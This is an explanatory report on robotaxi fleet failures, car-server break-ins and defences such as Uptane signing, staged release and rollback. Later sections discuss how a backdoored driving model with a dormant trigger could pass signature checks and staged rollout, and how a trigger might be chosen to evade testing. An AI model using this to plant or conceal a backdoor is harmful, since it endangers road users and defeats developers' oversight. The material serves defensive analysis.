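Researchers have mostly tested physical attacks on one car at a time, so evidence about whole fleets comes from accidents. Since 2023, several accidents have involved many robotaxis at once, or the same flaw in one car after another. Regulators, police and the companies have not attributed any of them to an attack. Months after the largest stoppage in China, in Wuhan, neither the operator nor the government had published a cause, so outsiders cannot rule out an attack.

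An accidental fleet-wide failure can show that a shared flaw passed the developer's tests and that its trigger reached several cars before the operator reacted. It also shows how stopped or straying cars affect a city. But it can't show how easily an attacker could have found the flaw beforehand or produced the trigger at a chosen moment, because the known triggers arose without anyone looking for a weakness.

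The known cases are also a skewed sample, because people film robotaxis that block a junction, but a flaw that no scene has triggered yet goes unrecorded. Crash rates don't fill this gap. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own finding that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, but an average doesn't show whether crashes are clustered.

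### A shared prediction error

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards while driving straight along a center turn lane. The pickup was angled into the lane to the right, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it with the car's front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and neither collision caused injuries, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo wrote.

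A towed vehicle normally follows the one pulling it, but this pickup's rearmost wheels pointed to one side, so it kept rolling out of line. Waymo says its software predicted this motion wrongly and doesn't mention failing to detect the pickup. A model trained on ordinary towing might have predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the tow truck and clear the lane, but the filing doesn't include that much detail about the error.

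This is the closest real-world case to the benchmark attacks on trajectory prediction, because another vehicle's unusual movement misled the model. But the movement was easy to notice, and a human driver would probably have kept clear. Because the vehicle was travelling along the road, it could also meet cars that would never have passed a fixed object.

Waymo estimated that all 444 cars with the old software had the defect. Only two of them hit the pickup, but Waymo didn't report in the filing how many others encountered it. If no others did, every car that encountered the trigger failed. An attacker would want to know the failure rate among cars that encounter the trigger, which can't be calculated from this accident. The recalled systems date back to March 2022, so the flaw may have been on the road for up to 21 months before anything exposed it.

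Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA four days later, on 15 December. It began updating the cars on 20 December and finished on 12 January. Its safety board decided in February that the collisions called for a recall report. The company submitted the report on 16 February, so the public could read about the flaw only after every Waymo car had been fixed.

About a week after the recall, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses commercial robotaxi services, suspended Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles and Sunnyvale for up to 120 days. The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) covers the two events together, but the collisions may have had little to do with the suspension. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* links the suspension to protests from San Francisco agencies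 and other groups. The commission approved the expansion the following month.

### A shared misreading of closed lanes

The failures in freeway construction zones began before the seven entries of 18 May 2026. On 11 April, one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, a safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

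On 18 May, the seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area got in a different way, by driving between the cones that separated the closed lanes from the open lane beside them. The measures Waymo took after the Phoenix entries had evidently not prevented this version of the problem.

According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception error. Overweighting other hazards would be a planner error, in which the car might detect the cones and still drive between them. Better sensing would help only with the perception error, and the filing doesn't specify how many of the seven cars made each error.

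Waymo's separate path-checking software, which is supposed to test each path against traffic laws, did not prevent the entries either. It may have relied on the same mistaken reading of the scene, in which case it would not have been an independent check. This is a guess, because the filing doesn't mention the software.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS San Francisco that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it. The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

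The filing gives only the date and region of the seven entries, so it is hard to tell whether they were simultaneous. The cars could have followed one another into a single closure or entered several closures over many hours.

The recall filing covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles and excludes those that could not drive on freeways without a human driver. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) wrongly describes the recalled vehicles as Waymo's whole fleet.

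The June update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. According to Waymo's filing, the cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car had the new software. Freedom Bunker gives the date as 29 July in Phoenix. The dates may differ because passenger trips restarted later than other driving.

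The entries into closed lanes started again in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises the new recall filing, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the 11 led to a collision or an injury. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing on the state's freeways without a human driver. The order cites three cars that drove into the same construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. It also cites a car on Interstate 280 that tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared. Several officers had to block the car with their cruisers before it stayed back, and the patrol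 had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

The dates in these accounts don't match. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a DMV spokesperson dates the three-car entry to 5 November and the highway patrol incident to the next day. AutoSpies' summary of the recall lists three entries on 9 November. These could be separate events, in which case three more cars entered closed lanes four days after the incident that alarmed the regulator, or one of the dates could be wrong.

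The ban has no end date, and the DMV will not lift it until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The DMV had adopted rules on 28 April that allow targeted restrictions, so it could close freeways to Waymo and leave the service running on city streets. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), it may still test on freeways outside California with human safety drivers.

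### Shared rules about when to stop and go

Some failures came from a driving rule that made sense for one car. One evening in April 2024, seven empty Waymo cars were returning to their San Francisco depot when they reached a road closure. The only way around it was the freeway, where Waymo did not yet have permission to drive without a human. The cars pulled away from the closure, stopped and blocked other drivers. The Washington Times (2024) suggests the freeway restriction was the likely reason. Waymo sent a roadside team and said it had solved the problem within 30 minutes.

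One ordinary closure was enough to stop seven cars because they were all returning to the same depot at the same time.

In the school-bus recall of December 2025, two reasonable rules conflicted. Waymo's cars are supposed to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but also to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains, based on Waymo's recall documents, that a waiting car could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on before the lights went off. Police issued 12 citations in less than two months.

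A software release of 20 August 2025 introduced the flaw, which remained until the release of 5 November, 11 weeks later. NHTSA opened its investigation in October after media reports of the violations. School buses are common, so the flaw's 11 weeks on the road are evidence against relying on tests to catch any flaw with a common trigger. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) limits the defect to "certain circumstances", so the cars may have handled many buses correctly in testing and on the road.

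Waymo's second recall of November 2026 concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The car seems not to have stored the officer's signal in memory, as most of the production cars tested by Wang and colleagues did with traffic signs.

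Waymo distributed the correction between mid-September and 6 November, about six months after the crash. The recall again covered 4,488 vehicles, although AutoSpies describes only one collision.

### A shared queue for human help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by the company's count they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the software sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance before the car proceeds. So many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed, as Waymo acknowledged in a statement carried by the Cyprus Mail.

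The driving model mostly did what its developers intended. The cars failed together because they were all waiting for the same staff to answer their requests. A service like this can cope well on an ordinary day but fail quickly after a moderate rise in demand. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly, but if 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute and reaches 60 cars after half an hour. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's statement gives no figures for requests or delays.

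The best figures on the consequences come from public records obtained by the magazine Fast Company and summarised by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of the cars by hand. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square.

The 1,600 figure counts long stops, and some cars probably stopped several times while others didn't stop at all. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 vehicles, which would average about two long stops per car. The 60 cars that needed moving made up 6% to 8% of the fleet.

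The stoppage affected emergency services directly:

- One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.
- Firefighters on their way to the substation spent several minutes getting past a stuck car, so the stoppage slightly delayed the response to the fire that had caused it.
- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone with the company, or nearly six minutes a call. Calls to 911 had meanwhile risen by 40%.

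Mayor Daniel Lurie also had trouble reaching the company. He eventually wrote to one of its chief executives and demanded that it suspend the service. The company did, and its cars were back on the road a day later. At a hearing in March, Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

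Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. It said the confirmation routine dated from early deployment and no longer suited the size of the fleet. Fewer confirmation requests should keep the queue short, but each car then crosses with less human checking. If the information about power cuts comes from a central server, the cars also depend on its accuracy.

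California regulators said they were looking into the blackout, and the DMV was already drafting rules for remote staff. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wanted operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets passed a certain size. Cummings also called for federal rules on backup remote assistance.

The April 2026 regulations deal with part of the problem. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them a comprehensive update of the state's rules. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also send an electronic order for a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.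 Such an order could keep more cars from driving into a blacked-out district, but it would do less for a car already stuck at a junction, waiting for a person to answer.

### A shared system fault in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had its largest fleet in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, its cars began stopping in traffic there, some of them on elevated ring roads. Wuhan's police hotline received the first reports at about 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). The police gave "system failure" as their preliminary finding and reported no injuries.

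In a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stalled. The share of the fleet is less certain because reports differ on the fleet's size. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* mentions hundreds of Baidu robotaxis in the city, whereas Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, gives more than 1,000. A hundred stalled cars would be about a tenth of a fleet of 1,000, but could be a third or more of a fleet of a few hundred. No account explains why the other cars didn't stall, or whether they were on the road.

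Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes one passenger who pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then called the customer hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered. Support staff had apparently become a bottleneck in Wuhan too, though this followed the stoppage and did not cause it.

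The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days after the outage, asserts that the lost connection made each car enter a minimal risk condition and stop where it was. It also reports several collisions in which other drivers rear-ended a stopped car. Customer service told one passenger that the problem was a network fault, which fits this explanation. An industry source quoted in the Chinese press thought something unexpected had triggered the cars' safety self-checks.

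On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings on the cause. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed it by 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu still had not explained what went wrong or what it had changed. "System failure" could cover a faulty update, an overloaded server, a broken network link or an intrusion, and each would need a different defence.

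If the cars did stop because they lost their connection, the safety rule that made them stop was partly at fault. Stopping in the middle lane of an elevated road isn't low-risk for one car, let alone a hundred. The commentary describes a draft national standard, completed on 16 June, that would require cars to rely on their onboard systems when communication or remote assistance fails.

China's response affected the whole industry. In April, three government agencies called a meeting with officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their fleets. Regulators stopped issuing new permits. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or enter new cities. The freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, although nobody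 had reported a fault in their cars. Their existing services continued.

The industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, residents saw Apollo Go cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, about four months after the service stopped, customers could reportedly order rides in three districts. FintecDaily describes a limited return, away from the busy centre, and some users in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

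### How quickly operators contained and repaired the failures

No public account gives the minute an operator first noticed a problem, so the table uses the first reported step that kept more cars from failing, and the time until the cars had corrected software.

| Case | Trigger | Vehicles affected | First containment | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, December 2023 | One badly towed pickup | 2 of 444 with the flaw | None reported before the update | Began after 9 days, finished after 32 |
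| Bay Area, May 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 7 of 3,871 with the flaw | Freeway restrictions after 1 day | Began after 29 days, finished after 42 |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents; 4,488 vehicles recalled | California ban after up to 6 weeks | Unfinished on 20 November |
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Dark traffic lights | Nearly 1,600 long stops among 800 to 1,000 cars | Service suspended, back a day later | Finished by early May 2026 |
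| Wuhan, March 2026 | Unpublished | At least 100 of several hundred or more | Service suspended the next day | Unpublished; partial return after 4 months |

The two failures involving a shared service or system affected many cars at once, while the flaws in reading the road affected few at a time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the recall figures cover cars in several states and the other two fleets were each in one city. But even if Waymo had only 1,000 cars in the Bay Area in May, seven would be 0.7%. These cases support the theoretical argument that a shared service can affect far more cars than a scene on one street can, though two large stoppages are a small sample.

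Failures were also easier to detect when cars stopped. Drivers and passengers in Wuhan called the police within minutes. When a car wrongly passes a school bus, its software detects no fault and the car may continue to its destination, so the operator has to find the mistake in the logs or hear about it from someone else. An attacker who caused subtle driving errors could therefore go unnoticed for longer than one who stopped the fleet, but would cause less immediate disruption.

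Operators usually contained a failure much faster than they repaired it. Waymo took a day to restrict freeway driving in May and about a month to begin installing new software. In the two mass stoppages, suspending the service kept cars from taking new passengers, but staff, police or firefighters still had to reach the cars already stuck in the road.

Whether a defect was fixed before it became public also varied. The towed-truck filing appeared after every car had the correction. The closed-lane recall of November 2026 became public while Waymo was still working on a fix, so anyone could read about a defect still in the software, although the cars were off the freeways by then.

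Repair times show when new software reached the cars, but the problem may continue after that. The first of the autumn's closed-lane incidents happened about three months after the last car received the June update. If a correction is incomplete, every car that receives it remains exposed. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles over the school-bus violations. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations happened after the company said it had fixed the problem.

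## Break-ins to vehicle servers and the protection of updates

An attacker who controlled the system that sends software repairs to every car could use it to send faulty software to all of them. That software could contain its own trigger, so the attacker would not have to place anything on a street or drive near any car.

Servers that send commands to cars carry a similar risk. Security researchers have broken into several of them and reported the flaws to the manufacturers. None of the researchers reported replacing a car's driving software.

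### What researchers could reach

In March 2017, the researcher Jason Hughes gained control of Mothership, the server through which Tesla exchanges commands and diagnostic data with its customers' cars. According to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*, he could send commands to any car in the fleet. From his home in North Carolina, he demonstrated this to Tesla's head of software security by moving a car in California.

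Hughes used Summon, a feature that lets owners move an empty car a few dozen feet. He could not have sent cars across a city, because Tesla's cars had no such function at the time. Robotaxis routinely take their destinations from a server, so an attacker with the same access to a robotaxi company's servers could do more damage.

Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, later told a Senate committee that nobody had ever been able to take control of the company's vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* disputes this, citing the Hughes case and a 2016 demonstration in which researchers operated a Tesla's brakes from 12 miles away. Moravy also said Tesla keeps its driving controls in a central layer that nobody can access from outside the car. This layer might block direct steering commands, but it still has to let Summon move the car.

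Most later cases involved the functions of an owner's phone app. Curry's *Hacking Kia* and *Hacking Subaru* describe two that he and other researchers found in 2024. Eaton's *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US* (2025) describes a break-in to a carmaker's dealer platform. The company repaired the platform within a week, according to CyberInsider's *Web Portal Flaws Allowed Hackers to Remotely Unlock Cars Across the U.S*. In the newest case, described in *Hacking Two Automakers* (2026), Shah and Curry reached the servers that handle customer logins for two unnamed carmakers.

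| Case | Cars in reach | Access | Driving functions | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, March 2017 | Whole fleet | Location, vehicle data, commands | One empty car moved with Summon | Main flaw within hours, the rest within days |
| Kia, June 2024 | Millions | Location, locks, engine start and stop, horn; cameras on some models | None shown | Up to 64 days |
| Subaru, November 2024 | All connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan | A year of location history, locks, engine start and stop | None shown | About 16 hours |
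| Dealer platform, February 2025 | Cars on a platform used by over 1,000 US dealerships | Unlocking, customer data | None shown | Within a week |
| Two unnamed carmakers, early 2026 | Connected cars of any customer on the affected servers | Location, locks, engine start and stop | None shown | About 2 hours |

Some of these figures for reach are estimates. Curry concluded from searches and tests on a few cars that the Subaru access covered three countries. Shah and Curry tested their full access only on American accounts and cars. Curry's list shows that many Kia models from 2018 and 2019 revealed only their location or nothing, although TechRadar's *Millions of Kia cars could have been hacked due to dealer* describes any Kia built after 2013 as exposed.

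*Grand theft telematics* (2025), by the security company Kaspersky, describes an audit that reached all the connected cars of one unnamed manufacturer. Kaspersky claims that an attacker could have forced gear shifts or switched off the engine while a car was moving. This is the only one of the cases since 2024 in which an intruder could reportedly have affected a moving car. Kaspersky sells security products, so independent confirmation would be useful.

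Access to every car doesn't necessarily let an attacker control them all at once. The Kia takeover needed about 30 seconds per car, so taking over 1,000 cars one after another would take more than eight hours. A program could handle many cars in parallel, but a company that looks for accounts suddenly gaining access to hundreds of cars can easily detect and block them.

Owners were unlikely to notice a break-in. In the Kia and Subaru cases, they received no notification that someone else had gained access. In the 2026 case, the researchers could divert the app's notifications away from the owner's phone, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A robotaxi company is more likely to notice because it monitors its whole fleet, unless the intruder also controls the system that shows staff where the cars are.

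Carmakers also give many of their employees wide access. Curry points out that a junior employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a driver in California without raising an alarm, because this is part of the job. A fleet operator could limit each staff account to a few cars at a time and require extra approval for access to more.

Researchers who want the flaws fixed discovered all of them, so these cases don't show how often criminals break in. According to Curry, no one exploited the Kia and Subaru flaws maliciously. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the accounts of the newest case don't mention whether anyone checked for malicious use. Those accounts also describe a separate weakness in one carmaker's Australian systems but don't give a repair date.

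Reported vulnerabilities in automotive software have shifted from the car's own computers to apps and cloud services, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car*. Researchers at the university and Chalmers University of Technology compared 413 vulnerabilities reported between 2022 and 2024 with those of the previous decade. More than a third of the recent vulnerabilities came from external apps, websites and cloud services, McRae (2026) reports in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*. Part of the shift could be due to researchers now looking more closely at these systems.

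### Genuine updates that disable machines

An update can also disable many machines without a break-in. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

The file contained new rules for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, one rule looked for a 21st piece of data when the software on the computer supplied only 20. The software then tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. A bug in the program CrowdStrike used to check such files before release had let this one through.

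CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had been switched off, but many of the others crashed at every restart, before they could download a correction. Staff had to repair them one by one, often in person. A car whose driving computer failed this way would need a technician at the roadside.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages but sent detection rules to all customers at once. A robotaxi operator could make the same mistake by testing a new driving model carefully while sending maps or settings straight to every car. CrowdStrike later began releasing its detection rules in stages too.

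Jeep had a smaller failure of this kind. Some owners of hybrid Wranglers reported sudden power losses while driving after installing a wireless update on 10 October 2025, according to *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*. The recall report filed with NHTSA explains that a communication fault could restart the computer that controls the hybrid drive, which could cut power without warning. The manufacturer opened an investigation four days after the update.

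WardsAuto reports that all of the more than 24,000 recalled Jeeps were believed to have the defect. They did not all stop together, because each lost power only when its affected computer restarted. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers almost as soon as they loaded it, so they failed within the same short period.

### How Uptane protects updates

Manufacturers protect updates with digital signatures. The developer uses a secret key to sign a file, and the car uses a matching public key to check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. But if the developer signs every update with the same key, anyone who steals that key can send any software to the whole fleet.

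Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, limits the damage from a stolen key. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute introduced it in 2017, building on an earlier design for ordinary software. It divides signing between four roles:

- Root lists the keys that the other roles may use, and can replace a stolen one.
- Targets lists the approved files, with the size and digital fingerprint of each.
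- Snapshot records which versions of these lists belong together, so an attacker can't combine old and new ones.
- Timestamp confirms which snapshot is the latest. It expires quickly, so an attacker can't keep presenting an old one as current.

Uptane also uses two repositories. The image repository holds all the approved software, and staff sign its list of files with keys that they keep offline. The director repository decides which files each car should install. It has to answer cars automatically, so its keys are online and easier to steal.

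An update then works as follows:

1. The car sends the director a signed list of the software it has installed.
2. The director replies with signed instructions for that car.
3. The car checks the signatures, expiry dates and version numbers of the director's instructions.
4. It makes the same checks on the image repository's lists.
5. It confirms that both repositories give the same size and fingerprint for the file.
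6. It downloads the file, calculates its fingerprint and checks that the file suits the hardware and isn't older than the installed version.
7. It installs the file and reports the result to the director.

The two repositories have to agree, so an attacker usually needs keys from both to install malicious software:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The network, but no keys | Delay or block updates |
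| The director and its online keys | Withhold updates, or send a car the wrong approved files |
| The image repository's offline Targets keys | Approve a malicious file, but not direct cars to install it |
| The director's keys and the offline Targets keys | Install malicious software |

This protection covers computers that make all the checks. Uptane lets small computers in a car, such as one that controls a door, check only the director's signature, so an attacker with the director's keys could install malicious software on them. A driving computer is powerful enough to make all the checks.

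An intruder who controls the director could still cause a mass stoppage by sending approved files that don't work together. Uptane lets developers record which versions are compatible. These records should block many bad combinations, but only if developers keep them complete.

Uptane protects software updates but not commands sent to the car. It would not have prevented Hughes from moving the Tesla in California, because Summon was already installed. An operator would need separate protection for commands, such as software in each car that rejects a command to stop in a live traffic lane.

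### What a signature cannot detect

A signature confirms that the developer approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show how the software will behave. The faulty Jeep update and the faulty CrowdStrike file were both genuine.

A poisoned driving model would pass these checks too. If the developer's tests don't include the trigger, staff will sign the model with their offline keys, and both repositories will list the same fingerprint. Every car will then accept the file and receive the same backdoor, even though Uptane has worked as intended.

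Signed records of the training process could reveal that someone swapped the finished model before staff signed it, but not that the approved recordings were poisoned.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator installs new software in a few cars, watches them for problems, then moves on to a larger group. Suppose the operator of the invented 1,000-car fleet releases a new model in four stages, and each car drives ten hours a day.

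The table compares three flaws. A common fault appears once in 100 hours of driving on average, a rare fault once in 10,000 hours, and a dormant backdoor only when the attacker's trigger is present. Each percentage is the chance that the flaw has appeared at least once by the end of that stage.

| Stage | Cars with the new model | Days | Hours driven in the stage | Common fault | Rare fault | Dormant backdoor |
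|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 200 | 86% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 2,000 | Almost 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 500 | 3 | 15,000 | Almost 100% | 82% | 0% |
| 4 | 1,000 | Until the next release | – | – | – | – |

The percentages come from a standard formula:

chance that the fault has appeared = 1 − e^(−failures per hour × hours driven so far)

Staged release works best against an update that disables cars immediately. Ten cars would stop on the first day, and the other 990 would keep running the old model. The common fault would probably also appear while only ten cars had the update, but the rare fault has an 18% chance of reaching the whole fleet undetected.

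The operator also has to recognise the fault, which is harder when a car drives illegally than when it stops. The first ten cars need to drive on varied roads, because a fault in handling closed freeway lanes would not show up in cars that never leave city streets.

A dormant backdoor passes every stage because the attacker can wait until the release is complete to trigger it. Making each stage ten times longer would not reveal the backdoor unless the trigger occasionally appeared by accident, in which case longer stages would help as they do with a rare fault.

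The type of trigger depends on what the attacker has altered. A driving model probably doesn't need the date, so a poisoned model would more likely respond to something on the road or in the map. Malicious code added elsewhere in the software could check the clock. Developers can look for a simple date trigger by running the software in a simulator with the date set forward, but an attacker could choose a less predictable signal, such as a message from a server.

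Staging also delays repairs. If the new version corrects a dangerous flaw, 500 of the 1,000 cars keep that flaw for the first seven days. An operator could shorten the stages for an urgent repair, but a rushed repair is more likely to contain a new mistake. The operator could instead keep the affected cars off the road or away from the relevant streets until they are updated, though this would reduce service.

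### Rollback and approval by several people

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the software. It solved the Jeep problem, according to The Drive's *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes*, and caused no new danger because the update had not fixed anything critical. The manufacturer could then develop a permanent fix while owners kept driving.

A car needs to be able to restore the old version of its software even when the new one fails. Many devices keep two copies of their software in separate storage and return to the older copy if the new one doesn't start properly. This protects against crashes like those caused by CrowdStrike's faulty update, but not against a driving model that starts normally and then makes bad decisions. The operator has to notice that problem and order the rollback.

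Attackers can also misuse rollback by reinstalling an old version with a known security flaw, which is why Uptane has cars reject older software. An operator can still restore an old driving model by signing it again as a new release. That requires the offline keys, so the operator should practise the procedure before an emergency.

Rolling back to an older model may not remove a backdoor, because the older model may have been trained on the same poisoned recordings. To choose a safe version, the operator would need to know when those recordings entered the training data, and that version might lack many later safety improvements.

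Requiring several people to approve a release protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen key. Uptane lets a developer require several signatures for a role. Suppose three people hold keys, any two can approve a release, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys that year is about 0.03%. The chance could be far higher if all three people keep their keys on similar laptops managed by the same administrator.

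A second approver adds little protection if both approvers read the same test report and the tests never activated the backdoor. A second approver who runs different tests or examines where the training data came from would add more.

The number of approvals can depend on the action. An operator might require two people to release new software but allow any one of them to halt a release. The right number is harder to set for emergency stops. San Francisco's blackout showed that an operator may need to suspend a whole service quickly, but a single employee who can stop every car is also a valuable target for an attacker. A command that sends cars to safe parking places would do less harm if misused than one that stops them where they are.

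### What the regulations and standards require

Two United Nations regulations, both in force since January 2021, deal directly with these risks. The European Union has required cybersecurity approval under Regulation 155 for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. Japan and South Korea have also adopted UN rules on cybersecurity and updates, either directly or through their own laws.

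UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system that covers a vehicle's development, production and use. The manufacturer has to assess risks, manage supplier risks, monitor for attacks and respond within a reasonable time. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks through company servers, stolen signing keys and tampering with software before an otherwise secure update. The last could reasonably include a poisoned model, but the regulation doesn't specify how to test training data or detect a backdoor.

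UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates from tampering, check that each update is compatible with the vehicles that will receive it, and keep records of what they changed. If an installation fails or is interrupted, the vehicle has to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. A poisoned model installs successfully, so this requirement would not apply. The regulation doesn't require staged release.

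ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Manufacturers who follow it identify possible attacks, estimate their likelihood and harm, and manage the risks throughout a vehicle's life. They often use it to help show that they comply with Regulation 155. The standard covers the electronic systems in vehicles but not company servers, although engineers can consider servers in their analysis. Its ratings of harm to road users cover safety, money, operation and privacy, with no separate rating for many vehicles failing at once.

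ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the choice and quality of training data, testing, evidence that a system is safe enough, and monitoring after release. These measures could expose some poisoned data or an unexpected change in behaviour, but the specification mainly addresses unintentional errors.

None of the four documents sets a limit on how many vehicles may fail together because they share a learned model. A regulator could still ask about this when it reviews a manufacturer's risk assessment under Regulation 155, since a fleet-wide attack is a foreseeable risk. The answer would depend on the regulator's expertise and how much the manufacturer disclosed.

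The two ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations, so they don't bind Waymo's American fleet. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal safety standards, and NHTSA can require a recall when it finds a safety defect. China has its own mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, which began to apply to new vehicle types in January 2026, three months before the stoppage in Wuhan.

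## Experiments on backup systems built differently

Signature checks and staged release can let through a driving model with a hidden flaw. A second system might catch that model's mistakes on the road, but only if it fails on different inputs. Software engineers have pursued this idea since 1978 as N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run at the same time, and the system acts on the majority answer.

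### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why programs written separately usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Early supporters of redundant software had assumed independence. Under that assumption, if each program failed on one input in 1,000, two would fail together on only one in a million.

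Their model starts with all the programmers who might have written the program. For any input, θ is the share of them whose programs would fail on it, so θ is high for hard inputs and close to zero for easy ones. If an operator picks two of the programs at random, the chance that both fail on a given input is θ × θ. The average over all inputs is:

chance that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + variance of θ

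E means the average over inputs, and (E[θ])² is what the figure would be if failures were independent. A variance can't be negative, so the true figure is never lower than that. The two are equal only if every input is equally hard. This holds even if the teams never speak to each other, because the correlation comes from the problem they are solving.

Suppose θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail together on one in 100 of the hard inputs, or one in 10,000 of all inputs. That is a hundred times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

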